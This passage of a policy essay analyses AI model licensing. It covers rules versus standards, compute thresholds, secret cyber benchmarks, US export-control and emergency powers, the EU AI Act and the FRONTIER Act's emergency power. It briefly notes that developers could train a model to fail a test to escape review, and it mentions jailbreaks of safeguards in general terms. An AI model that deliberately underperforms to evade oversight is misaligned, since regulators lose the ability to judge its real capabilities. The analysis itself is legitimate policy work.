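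He also thinks that people comply better with rules because they can easily find out what the law requires. Under a vague standard, some cautious people give up harmless activities, and some reckless people do harmful things because they expect to get away with them. A court may eventually reach a subtle judgement, but it cannot guide people who could not predict it.

Rules can be subtler than standards. Kaplow points out that tax codes are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked what a taxpayer ought to pay. A vaguely worded law can also be precise in practice. If everyone knows that courts will follow a particular government study, a law that uses only the word "hazardous" works almost like a list of hazards. A vague AI licensing law could become similarly precise if officials always restricted the models that a public testing report rated as severe. The administration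 seems to have moved away from public reporting. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, cites reports that, days after the June order, it told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests models, to stop publishing its assessments.

Licensing doesn't quite fit Kaplow's model, in which people act first and are judged later. He notes that an official decides whether to grant a licence before the activity begins, so the difference between rules and standards may hardly matter. A developer who needs a licence to release a model will get an answer before releasing it. But the developer trains the model before the review, and may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it by then. Kaplow allows that his analysis still applies to the extent that a later decision affects what people do beforehand. In AI licensing, exact criteria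 therefore matter most to a company deciding what to train.

### How many reviews make a rule worth writing

An illustration with invented figures shows how the costs trade off. Suppose that a precise rule about which models to restrict costs $10 million to write, mostly for research, and that each review under it then costs $0.1 million. A standard costs only $1 million to write, but each review costs $1 million because experts have to argue about every model from scratch. For n reviews, the total costs in millions of dollars are:

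- rule: 10 + 0.1n
- standard: 1 + n

The two are equal at ten reviews, when each costs $11 million. Below ten the standard is cheaper, and above ten the rule is.

Now suppose that AI changes so quickly that officials have to write the rule afresh every year at full cost, while the standard is vague enough to leave alone. Over five years the costs come out like this, in millions of dollars:

| Reviews over five years | Rule written once | Rule rewritten every year | Standard |
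|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.5 | 50.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 11 | 51 | 11 |
| 20 | 12 | 52 | 21 |
| 60 | 16 | 56 | 61 |

The break-even point rises from ten reviews in total to about 54, or roughly eleven a year. Six companies that each submitted two models a year would bring the number to twelve, just above that point. If officials reviewed only each company's biggest release of the year, there would be only six reviews a year, and the standard would be cheaper.

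Whether the rule is worth writing depends largely on the cost of revising it. If the original research holds up and officials can update the rule for $2 million a year, writing and updating it costs $18 million over five years, and the rule pays for itself at 19 reviews, fewer than four a year. Kaplow points out that the prospect of change generally reduces a rule's benefit but doesn't eliminate it, because people still have guidance in the meantime. Legislatures, for example, often revise tax codes but still keep them rather than impose a general duty to pay a reasonable amount.

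The example leaves out the harm from a dangerous model that gets through and the loss from a harmless one that officials delay, which are probably larger than the costs it counts. It also ignores who pays, since the government pays to write a rule, but much of the cost of a vague standard falls on developers, who have to hire lawyers and guess what it requires. Kaplow mentions the concern that regulators may care more about their own costs than about private ones. If so, an agency left to itself will write fewer rules than it should.

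### Training compute as a rule

The best-known exact rule in AI law is a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. These are counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. Unless the developer can show otherwise, it must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy, notes that US proposals have mostly used 10^26, ten times the EU figure. That threshold appeared in the previous federal rules, in California's bill SB 1047 (which the governor vetoed in 2024) and in the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026. None of these measures made a licence depend on training compute, but a licensing law easily could.

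De Mooy understands why lawmakers like compute as a criterion. They can measure it, a developer knows it before training starts, and it depends on expensive hardware that is hard to hide. Few other criteria would let a company know so early whether the law applies.

Compute is only a proxy for danger, however, and any proxy will cover some harmless cases (over-inclusion) and miss some dangerous ones (under-inclusion). A threshold of 10^26 operations, for example, could cover a model that writes well in ninety languages but is useless to a hacker, while missing a much smaller model trained specifically to attack software.

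The choice of number determines which models a rule covers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. The OpenAI figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group. All three models are above the European threshold and below the American one. A US licensing office with a trigger of 10^26 would have had no reason to look at GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds and about a sixth of GPT-4's total, although most people would call DeepSeek-V3 the better model.

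*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes gains in training efficiency as the most widely discussed threat to compute thresholds. Researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train, so a developer needs less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. As a result, increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold, while quite ordinary products from the largest companies rise above it as those companies' budgets grow.

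Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. So a company could train a general model with 9 × 10^25 operations, fine-tune it for hacking, and still use fewer than 9.1 × 10^25 in total. The American threshold would not apply, even though the fine-tuning made the model dangerous.

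A third problem is inference, the computing a model does when it answers a question. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing thresholds and finds that none includes it. Yet a model often does better if it reasons for longer, or produces many answers and keeps the best. The paper suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that uses more inference. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but a hundredfold difference would make either threshold nearly pointless.

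One response is to count both. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of logarithms, which can be written as

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

where a and b are weights that somebody has to choose. Because of the logarithms, each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same amount to the score, however large the model already is. The paper admits that the measure is imperfect. For a licensing office the main difficulty would be that training compute is fixed before release, whereas customers decide afterwards how long to let the model think. Officials would have to guess the second number, and much of the certainty that made compute attractive would be gone.

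Experts do not agree on where to put the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Only four name thresholds, and the level above which they would prohibit training ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 floating-point operations, a factor of a thousand. Some of this variation reflects different views about how dangerous AI is, but it also shows that an exact number can still be rather arbitrary. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

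Many defenders of compute thresholds make a weaker claim than the one Hooker attacks. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the thresholds an excellent initial filter in its comments on a draft California report, and recommended capability tests as a complement. It wants definitions that track risk, resist circumvention, and are both clear and flexible, along with periodic reviews and a designated body with the expertise to update them. This position seems right. If the threshold only determines which models get a closer look, including too many does little harm, because officials can quickly clear a harmless model. Missing a model that should have been included is worse, because nobody examines it at all, so the threshold should be set low. A threshold that determined by itself who may release a model would have to avoid both errors, and compute is not accurate enough for that.

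*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that a developer's size, rather than a model's characteristics, should trigger regulation. A company can redesign a training run to stay under a threshold much more easily than it can stop being large. But a licensing office would still need to know which of the company's models to refuse permission to release, and a small firm that fine-tuned somebody else's model would escape regulation. The proposal therefore suits general duties, such as managing risk properly, better than release licensing.

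### Starting with principles

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Principles to Rules* that governments should start mostly with principles and make the requirements more like rules as people learn what works. A principle, which is close to Kaplow's standard, might require frontier AI systems to be safe and secure, whereas a rule would require developers to test for dangerous capabilities by following a particular protocol. Schuett and colleagues expect detailed rules to become outdated and to encourage developers to tick boxes. They also recommend that regulators and third parties closely watch how developers comply, and that governments urgently build up regulators' expertise.

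Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind the argument. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, and that many safety practices are still new. Developers are best placed to invent better practices, but their incentives differ from the public interest. Regulators lack expertise and information, and can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Finally, they assume that developers can handle uncertainty about what the regulator wants. Schuett and colleagues say that anyone who rejects these assumptions may prefer more rules.

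The events of 2026 mostly support the first assumption, since few people drafting rules in 2024 would have described anything like Mythos. The last assumption looks weaker. Anthropic could survive 19 days without its best models, but a start-up might not, and uncertainty about regulation also affects organisations that use the models. De Mooy points out that universities, hospitals and banks build on them, and found out in June that the government could switch off an important supplier without warning. The assumption about expertise can also be used to argue against discretion. Officials who know too little to write a good rule probably also know too little to use their judgement well, which is presumably why Schuett and colleagues treat regulatory capacity as urgent.

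Their argument also concerns safety duties rather than the power to stop a release. A developer with a duty to make its systems "safe and secure" can choose its own methods because the words are vague. But an official who may refuse a licence to any system that is not "safe and secure" can refuse almost anyone, because nobody can prove that a frontier model is safe. Starting with principles is therefore much riskier for licensing than for safety duties, unless something else limits the official.

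Somebody also has to turn experience into rules. Courts do this through precedent, which Kaplow describes as a partial conversion of a standard into a rule. A court decides a case and publishes its reasons, and everyone can then rely on them. Kaplow doubts that this is often worth waiting for, because courts frequently set precedents with little more information than they had at the beginning, and a government that wants information can commission a study. But people can at least read a precedent. In June 2026 officials held up releases by two companies without publishing an explanation that a third company could use. An office that starts with principles and doesn't publish its decisions may well develop rules over time, but only its own staff will know them.

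More recent proposals tend to ask for public criteria sooner. De Mooy wants thresholds published now, with an authority to update them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal, would have government agencies publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The commitments in the White House accord are much closer to principles. According to CNA, the companies that signed it have agreed to announce by the end of December a process for controls that, among other things, ensure models do not access technical systems "in unexpected ways". The accord provides for outside auditors but not for the close oversight by a regulator that Schuett and colleagues considered essential.

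### The classified benchmark and the case for secrecy

Trump's June order, as printed in the Federal Register, made the cyber benchmark classified and left officials to decide when to share their assessments. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order itself does not define a covered frontier model. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to publish a review's results or even say that a review had happened. Little became public beyond Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI had submitted its new Astra model and that the process was "productive".

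Keeping the benchmark secret has advantages. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but acknowledges the main one, which is that an adversary who could study the benchmark might work out which exploits the American government can and can't detect. If the test contained real, unpatched flaws, publishing it would also show criminals where to break in.

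Developers could misuse a public test. A company that wanted a good result could train its model on the test questions, and one that wanted to avoid review could train its model to fail them. In both cases the score would no longer be reliable. Kaplow accepts that more specific rules may help people who are trying to evade the law, as with tax fraud, and that some uncertainty may be useful in such cases.

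Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, an opinion column, offers a more relaxed defence of secrecy. It compares AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, when people could fly but did not yet know how to do it safely, and suggests that the government has no good test to hide. It argues that the reviews are useful because they show the government early what is coming, which could help it both attack and defend computer networks, and that governments would want to keep this information to themselves anyway. The lack of a good test is a poor reason for secrecy, because officials could publish an immature test and call it provisional. The value of early information is a better reason, but it mainly justifies hiding what the reviews find. The column also concedes that nobody runs secret tests for medicines or car safety, since secrecy does not inspire confidence.

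Nobody can follow secret criteria. A developer cannot keep a model below a threshold it doesn't know, or add safeguards to satisfy an examiner whose standards it has never seen. In Kaplow's terms, this is especially wasteful. The government pays the high cost of writing an exact rule, but developers behave as they would under a vague standard because they learn the rule's content only when officials apply it to them. The exact rule does still make reviews cheaper and more consistent.

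Secrecy about the criteria also harms some groups more than others. The newsletter post *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (hightechir) observes that a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by approaching the government, which pushes companies into a supposedly voluntary scheme. Hickok adds that smaller companies, academics and journalists cannot tell what the threshold is, how officials set it or whether they apply it consistently. Even some people who build the models may not know these things if they lack security clearance. The large companies are better off because, as Stan reported, they were the ones that had read the framework.

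Officials could also hide criteria that have nothing to do with security. The Center for American Progress finds it easy to imagine the administration secretly demanding changes to a model's outputs as a condition of release, though it has no evidence that this has happened. If the criteria were public and covered only cyberattacks, a developer who received such a demand could point out that the criteria did not cover it.

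Lawyers for companies see some benefit in the vagueness. In an analysis on Mondaq, one law firm says that leaving the definition to a classified process preserves flexibility but makes it unclear where officials will set the threshold. Officials can also revise a published threshold, however, so publishing it would only take away their ability to change it unnoticed.

Both sides can be largely right because they are mostly talking about different documents. The good reasons for secrecy apply to the test questions and some of the results, while the complaints are mainly about the threshold for review and the standard a model has to meet. A regulator can publish the threshold and the standard and still keep the test questions secret, just as a school can publish its syllabus and pass mark but withhold the exam paper until the exam.

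### Encryption keys and chip limits as precedents

De Mooy proposes publishing the limits but keeping the government's methods of assessment classified, and says that export control has worked this way for decades. The government has published limits for encryption and computing hardware, so companies could work out their obligations.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits (ones and zeros), and each extra bit doubles the work of trying every possible key. In the 1990s the United States generally allowed companies to export mass-market software with 40-bit keys but controlled stronger products much more tightly. The current export rules use 56 bits as a dividing line for the most common type of cipher. Any manufacturer could check its own product's key length, and the NSA never had to explain how it broke codes.

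A foreign bank could reasonably guess from the published limit that American intelligence could break the encryption in a 40-bit product, since Washington freely allowed its export. The limit also became outdated. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that found a 56-bit key in less than three days.

Companies can design products to stay under a public threshold, as Nvidia did with US export limits on AI chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded published limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with a connection slow enough to meet the second limit. Commerce rewrote the formula a year later. Supporters of secrecy can fairly cite this as gaming. But Nvidia was also selling what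 the government had said it could sell, and when officials decided that the limit was in the wrong place, they could see what had gone wrong and change the rule in public.

De Mooy wants an equivalent for AI. Officials would publish a screen based on compute or capability, and update it as the technology changes, while their detailed attack tests stayed classified. A developer should be able to predict before the end of a training run whether officials will review the model. She would also have the government publish the types of capability that trigger a review, the evidence it requires, and how the NSA's director reaches a decision. Because a screen can miss things, she would back it up with tests for dangerous capabilities, checks for important changes after training, incident reports and attention to how widely a company releases a model. (Her proposals for deadlines are a separate matter.)

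### Whether the division works for cyber capability

Key length is a fixed property of a product, whereas a model's cyber capability depends on the target, the tools and the time available. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), Mozilla used the Mythos model to fix 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier version of Claude had found. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were serious. Neither number measures the model's cyber capability, because the two companies searched different software and probably put different amounts of staff time and computing into it.

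A government could solve this by giving every model the same software, tools and budget. But a threshold of 62 on a classified benchmark would mean almost nothing to a developer who has not seen the test. A manufacturer in 1996 could understand "40 bits" without knowing anything about the NSA's computers. Officials therefore cannot simply publish the cyber threshold and hide the test, as they could with encryption, and need some other public trigger.

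Compute is the obvious candidate for a published threshold. A developer whose model exceeded it would expect a review, and the classified test would determine what happened next. This would work quite well for the largest new models, which officials have mostly worried about. R&D World reports that cheap open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) and small specialized ones fall below the threshold for now. Simon Mattias Koser, a co-founder of the AI start-up Tzafon, told the publication that a small model cannot yet really find vulnerabilities on its own. If that changes, a compute threshold will miss some of the models that matter most. Officials would then need a power to review models below the threshold, and the more often they used it, the less other developers could rely on the threshold.

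Officials could instead describe the capability in words. They might announce a review of any model that can, without human help, find an unknown flaw in widely used software and write a working attack. Developers already test for such capabilities and would usually know if their model had this one. In Kaplow's terms this is still a standard, since people can argue about "widely used" and "without human help", but it is much narrower than "unacceptable risk". Officials could reduce the arguments further by publishing old versions of their test after replacing them, so developers could see roughly what counts.

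*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes a hazard scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. The nuclear categories depend largely on how much radioactive material a facility holds, which its operator can measure. Biosafety levels depend more on experts' judgement about a particular organism and its intended use. Cyber capability is closer to biosafety in this respect. Biologists have worked with published biosafety levels for decades, although nobody can reduce them to one number. However, they have had far longer to study anthrax than anyone has to study a newly released AI model.

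A public description of a single model's abilities would still leave gaps. De Mooy notes that dangerous abilities increasingly come from several models working together, with access to tools and data, so a company might combine components that each fall below the threshold into a system that exceeds it. A good trigger would have to cover the combined system, and it is not obvious who would have to report it.

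The Fable 5 case shows a more basic limitation, which is that a developer can know exactly what triggers a review and still not know what would get its model restricted. Anthropic hardly needed a public screen to learn that the government would want to examine the model, because government testers had been attacking its safeguards before the launch. It needed to know what would lead officials to restrict the model, in particular how easy a jailbreak would have to be and how useful to an attacker.

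The government could publish a standard for this too. For example, it could follow Anthropic's own argument and treat a jailbreak as grounds for a restriction only if it gives attackers something they cannot already get from other models on the market. Both sides could test this by running the same task on rival models, and officials would not have to reveal how they had learned of the jailbreak. But the standard suits developers, which is a reason to be wary of it. Each new release would add to what attackers can already get, so a series of small steps, none of which justified a restriction, could end with a very dangerous model on the market. To prevent this, officials would have to compare new models with a fixed list of older ones and announce when they changed the list.

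## Statutory limits on the power to block a model

A statute binds officials more firmly than criteria they publish themselves, because they can withdraw their own criteria a week later, while only Congress can change a statute and officials who exceed it act unlawfully. A legislature that wants to allow dangerous models to be blocked can specify who decides, on what grounds, how strong the evidence must be, what the official may order, and how long the order lasts.

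These limits serve different purposes. If a law names the Commerce Secretary, developers know whom to persuade and voters know whom to blame. If the only permitted ground is help with weapons, he can't block a model for giving answers that annoy the president. The standard of proof determines whether he can act on mixed evidence. Suppose testers see a 30% chance that a model could help someone black out a city. An official can block it if the law requires only reasonable grounds for concern, but not if he must show that the danger is more likely real than not. A law may also require him to try a smaller remedy, such as cutting off one group of users, before imposing a total ban. An expiry date shifts the burden of delay from the developer to the official. An order that lapses after 90 days ends unless he renews it, whereas an open-ended order stays in force until the developer persuades him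 to end it.

In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that imposed restrictions "until further notice" and gave no basis for them, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a republished Bloomberg report. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

In an essay shortly before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government block a model only for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also wanted third-party assessment and protection against political favouritism. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly asks for a "fair and clearly defined procedure" to restrict a model. But Forecast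 International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) points out that the government apparently acted on one of Amodei's four risks and was prompted by a third party, Amazon. Limiting the grounds for blocking a model would probably not have been enough to stop the Fable directive. Limits on the proof required, the remedy and the duration of a block would have mattered more.

### The export statute behind the letter

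Mayer Brown identified two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One of them, the Export Control Reform Act's provision on interim controls, helps the government more than its critics tend to admit. It directs Commerce to place "appropriate" controls on emerging technologies and allows those controls to be interim. The provision lists informing a person that an export needs a licence as an example, so Congress knew that Commerce would send letters like this one.

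However, the provision covers technologies that officials have identified through a process, set out in the same section, that involves several departments and allows public comment. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, told Congress that assessing the risk is CAISI's job. He may well be right that "is informed" letters need no review by other departments, but neither point shows that anyone had identified Anthropic's models as the statute describes. If nobody had, the regulation on military intelligence had to authorize the whole directive.

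Letters of this kind normally concern particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes the usual case, in which Commerce tells an American chip company that it needs a licence to supply certain Chinese customers, and often publishes a broader rule later. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, covered every foreign national. When he relaxed it on 26 June, he wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The regulation does concern diversion, but nothing in it explains how an organisation gets onto a list of trusted partners.

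In its defence, the administration says it had no better tool than export controls. A senior White House official told Politico that they were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic disputes how serious the problem was, but officials who honestly feared an attack had no statute written for blocking a model. This explains why they stretched export control law, and it is a reason to write a statute for the purpose.

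### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal framework "facially plausible", but thought its reach depends on whether Commerce meant to control the model's weights, its dangerous answers, or any use of the running model.

The weights fit export law best, since they are the technology itself. But Fable's weights never left Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would have applied only to the foreign employees who work with them. Rozenshtein notes that those employees may include the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

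A model's dangerous answers might also count as exports. The export rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so if Fable explained to someone in Moscow how to build controlled hacking software, the explanation might itself be an export of technology. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter named the models, not any kind of answer. A concern about hacking advice would also justify blocking only that advice, and most people use a model for things like spreadsheets and emails. Commerce could defend a ban on the whole service only as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters did not work well enough, which was the fact in dispute.

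The broadest theory, that any foreign use is an export, is the weakest. Commerce's export bureau wrote in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release of it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover remote use. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

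Anthropic would have had a difficulty of its own if it had gone to court. The rules exempt software that its owner has widely disseminated, and Harvard Law Review considers this a plausible way out. But a company that says its customers never receive the software can hardly add that it has distributed the software widely. (Lawyers do argue in the alternative, but a judge would notice.)

*The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street, makes the practical objection that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. This is a good argument about models that anyone can download, but a hosted model has a chokepoint in the data centres that run it, and Anthropic cut off access there within hours.

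The Commerce Department could instead have put model weights on its published list of controlled items. The Biden administration issued a rule to do this, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Even under that rule, it would have been unclear whether the controls applied to chats with a hosted model.

### Emergency economic powers and the Defense Production Act

The government can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) without settling what counts as an export. Once the president declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, he can prohibit transactions in property in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury already uses this power to stop Americans from providing certain cloud services to Russia.

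However, Congress has excluded "informational materials" in any format from the Act. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exception to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok. A chatbot's answers seem at least as informational as TikTok's videos. The government's best reply is that the Treasury has long confined the exception to material that already exists, whereas a model writes each answer on request. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the Fable directive, has raised the exception in its complaint, but Lutnick relied on the export statute, which has no such exception. The Act also requires a suitable emergency. Harvard Law Review finds that the existing declaration, on foreign threats to American information technology, is a poor fit because it concerns imports.

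The Defense Production Act of 1950 is mainly a law for getting things made. It allows the president to make companies prioritise defence contracts, and to allocate materials, services and facilities. It also lets the government demand information, a power Biden used to require developers to report large training runs. A president could probably use the act to give military cyber defenders priority access to Mythos. To use it to stop a release, he would have to argue that the power to allocate a service includes the power to deny it to everyone else.

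The president may not use the Act to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the defence need cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to civilian supply. A hosted model is not scarce in the ordinary sense, since its developer can serve one more customer by adding computing power, although the chips that provide this power can be scarce. Congress also gave most of the Act an expiry date, so it has to keep deciding whether the president should have these powers.

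### How courts would treat a broad reading

For forty years federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. A judge would therefore decide whether a chat reply is an export, rather than whether Commerce could reasonably call it one. The department's earlier opinions that cloud use is not an export would probably weaken its case.

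*Loper Bright* still leaves agencies some discretion, because the Court recognised that Congress sometimes lets an agency make a choice, often by using a word such as "appropriate". The interim-controls provision contains that word. If a judge decided that the statute covered Fable at all, Commerce would have considerable freedom to decide how strict the controls should be.

Under the major questions doctrine, as applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance needs clear authorization from Congress. Judges are especially suspicious when the agency finds that power in a provision that nobody has used that way before. Critics can say that the power to switch off the country's best AI models is that significant. Commerce can answer that it required a licence for only two products of one company, and for only 18 days. The critics'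 argument seems stronger, because the reading Commerce needs would let officials require a licence for every hosted American model for as long as they liked.

In February 2026 the Court applied similar scepticism to emergency powers. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it held six to three that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, although the statute lets the president "regulate" imports. Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues in the majority relied partly on the major questions doctrine and refused to make an exception for emergencies, while the three liberal justices thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. Justice Kavanaugh, who dissented, would not have applied the doctrine to foreign affairs. No majority has therefore settled whether the doctrine applies to a national security measure like the Fable directive.

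The tariff ruling also weakens a broad reading of IEEPA less than one might expect. A tariff is a tax, and the power to tax belongs to Congress. IEEPA doesn't mention tariffs, but it does mention prohibiting transactions, so its text would more firmly support a ban on foreign access to a model. Lutnick used a different statute, so the ruling affects his directive only by analogy. A challenger might struggle to get a court to consider that analogy, because export law exempts Commerce from most ordinary judicial review.

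All these cases concern whether Congress granted a power, not whether it limited that power, so a clear grant of unlimited power would leave little room for a challenge under *Loper Bright* or the major questions doctrine. An older rule against delegating legislative power does require Congress to give officials an "intelligible principle" to follow. But the Court has accepted principles as loose as "the public interest", and it has not struck down a federal statute on this ground since 1935. Legislators who want a narrow power will therefore have to write the limits into the statute.

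### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires no permission to release a general-purpose model. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but it need not wait for an answer.

The Commission can intervene afterwards. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough or it wants to investigate a systemic risk, evaluate the model itself through an API or with access to the source code. Article 93 then allows it to request that the developer meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

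The EU's grounds for restricting a model are looser than one would expect. The Commission can request mitigation only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Withdrawal, the harshest measure, has no such condition and need only be "necessary and appropriate". European courts also require official measures to be proportionate, so a late form would hardly justify a recall. Even so, the strongest remedy should have been given the strictest ground. The range of risks is also wide. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, the EU regime covers more models, risks and harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, than any current American state law.

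The Act's procedures restrain the Commission more than its grounds for restricting a model do. The Commission must state its reasons, tell the developer what remedies are available, and normally allow at least ten working days for a response before it acts, though it can act sooner in an urgent case. It can also open a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make the developer's resulting commitments legally binding. Anthropic got its models back through a similar bargain in June, but the export rules did not set out how such a bargain should work. A developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or even increase a fine. However, the Act sets no time limit on a restriction. The enforcement powers applied only from 2 August 2026, so there is little experience of how the Commission will use them.

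### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes duties that increase with the developer's size. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on it by the time of release and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to follow a published safety framework and undergo an annual audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also need an independent verifier.

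Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The Secretary therefore could not use section 8 against a model for perceived political bias.

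The word "imminent" limits the power to block a model much less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, which requires the risk to be near but not the disaster itself. A model that today creates a material chance of an attack three years from now would apparently qualify.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order. He would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip both if he explained in writing that there was no time. The order would lapse within 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. To keep blocking the model, he would have to issue a final order with written findings. This would last 90 days, and he could renew it repeatedly if he made a fresh finding each time. Every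 order would have to include the criteria for lifting it. Each day of disobedience could cost a developer $10 million, and a person who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for ten years.

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence", a phrase the bill doesn't define. Federal contracting officials use the phrase when they suspend companies suspected of misconduct, and there it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts borrowed that meaning, the standard would be well below "more likely than not".

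On the whole, Anthropic would have been better off under section 8 in June. It would have received a statement of the basis for the order, a list of conditions for ending it and, at a hearing, the information Lutnick relied on. But no court could have reviewed a provisional order before a final one was issued, except on constitutional grounds. The Fable controls lasted 18 days, so they would have ended nearly four weeks before the provisional period did.

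It is also unclear whether the jailbreak would have met the test. Anthropic argued that rival models gave the same help. The bill excludes information that people can get from public sources "other than a foundation model", so the government's lawyers would argue that a competitor's chatbot does not count as such a source. But the clause on weapons covers only assistance "that is not publicly available", without that qualification, so the developer's lawyers would argue that help from rival models counts as publicly available.

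Another provision would make section 8 the only means by which any federal official, including the president, could limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Without that provision, a Secretary who disliked the new procedure could go back to export letters. But the restriction applies only when the official acts on that ground. Lutnick relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence, which need not involve a catastrophe as the bill defines it. A later Secretary could cite the same rule and claim that section 8 did not apply. The developer could sue and argue that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason, but it would need evidence of what officials were thinking.

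One clause may discourage the Secretary from publishing methods for judging these risks. If he has published any, he must use them to prepare a technical assessment before he makes a finding; otherwise, he can skip the assessment.

Other critics think the power is too weak. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that the government could "see a lot, but still only act on large events". For example, the theft of a model's weights would be a reportable incident but would not by itself justify an order. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, on the same forum, objects that the bill gives most of the work to a new under secretary for AI security but creates that official's office in a single line of the definitions. The Secretary would have to consult the under secretary about emergency orders but could ignore the advice.

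### The other American drafts

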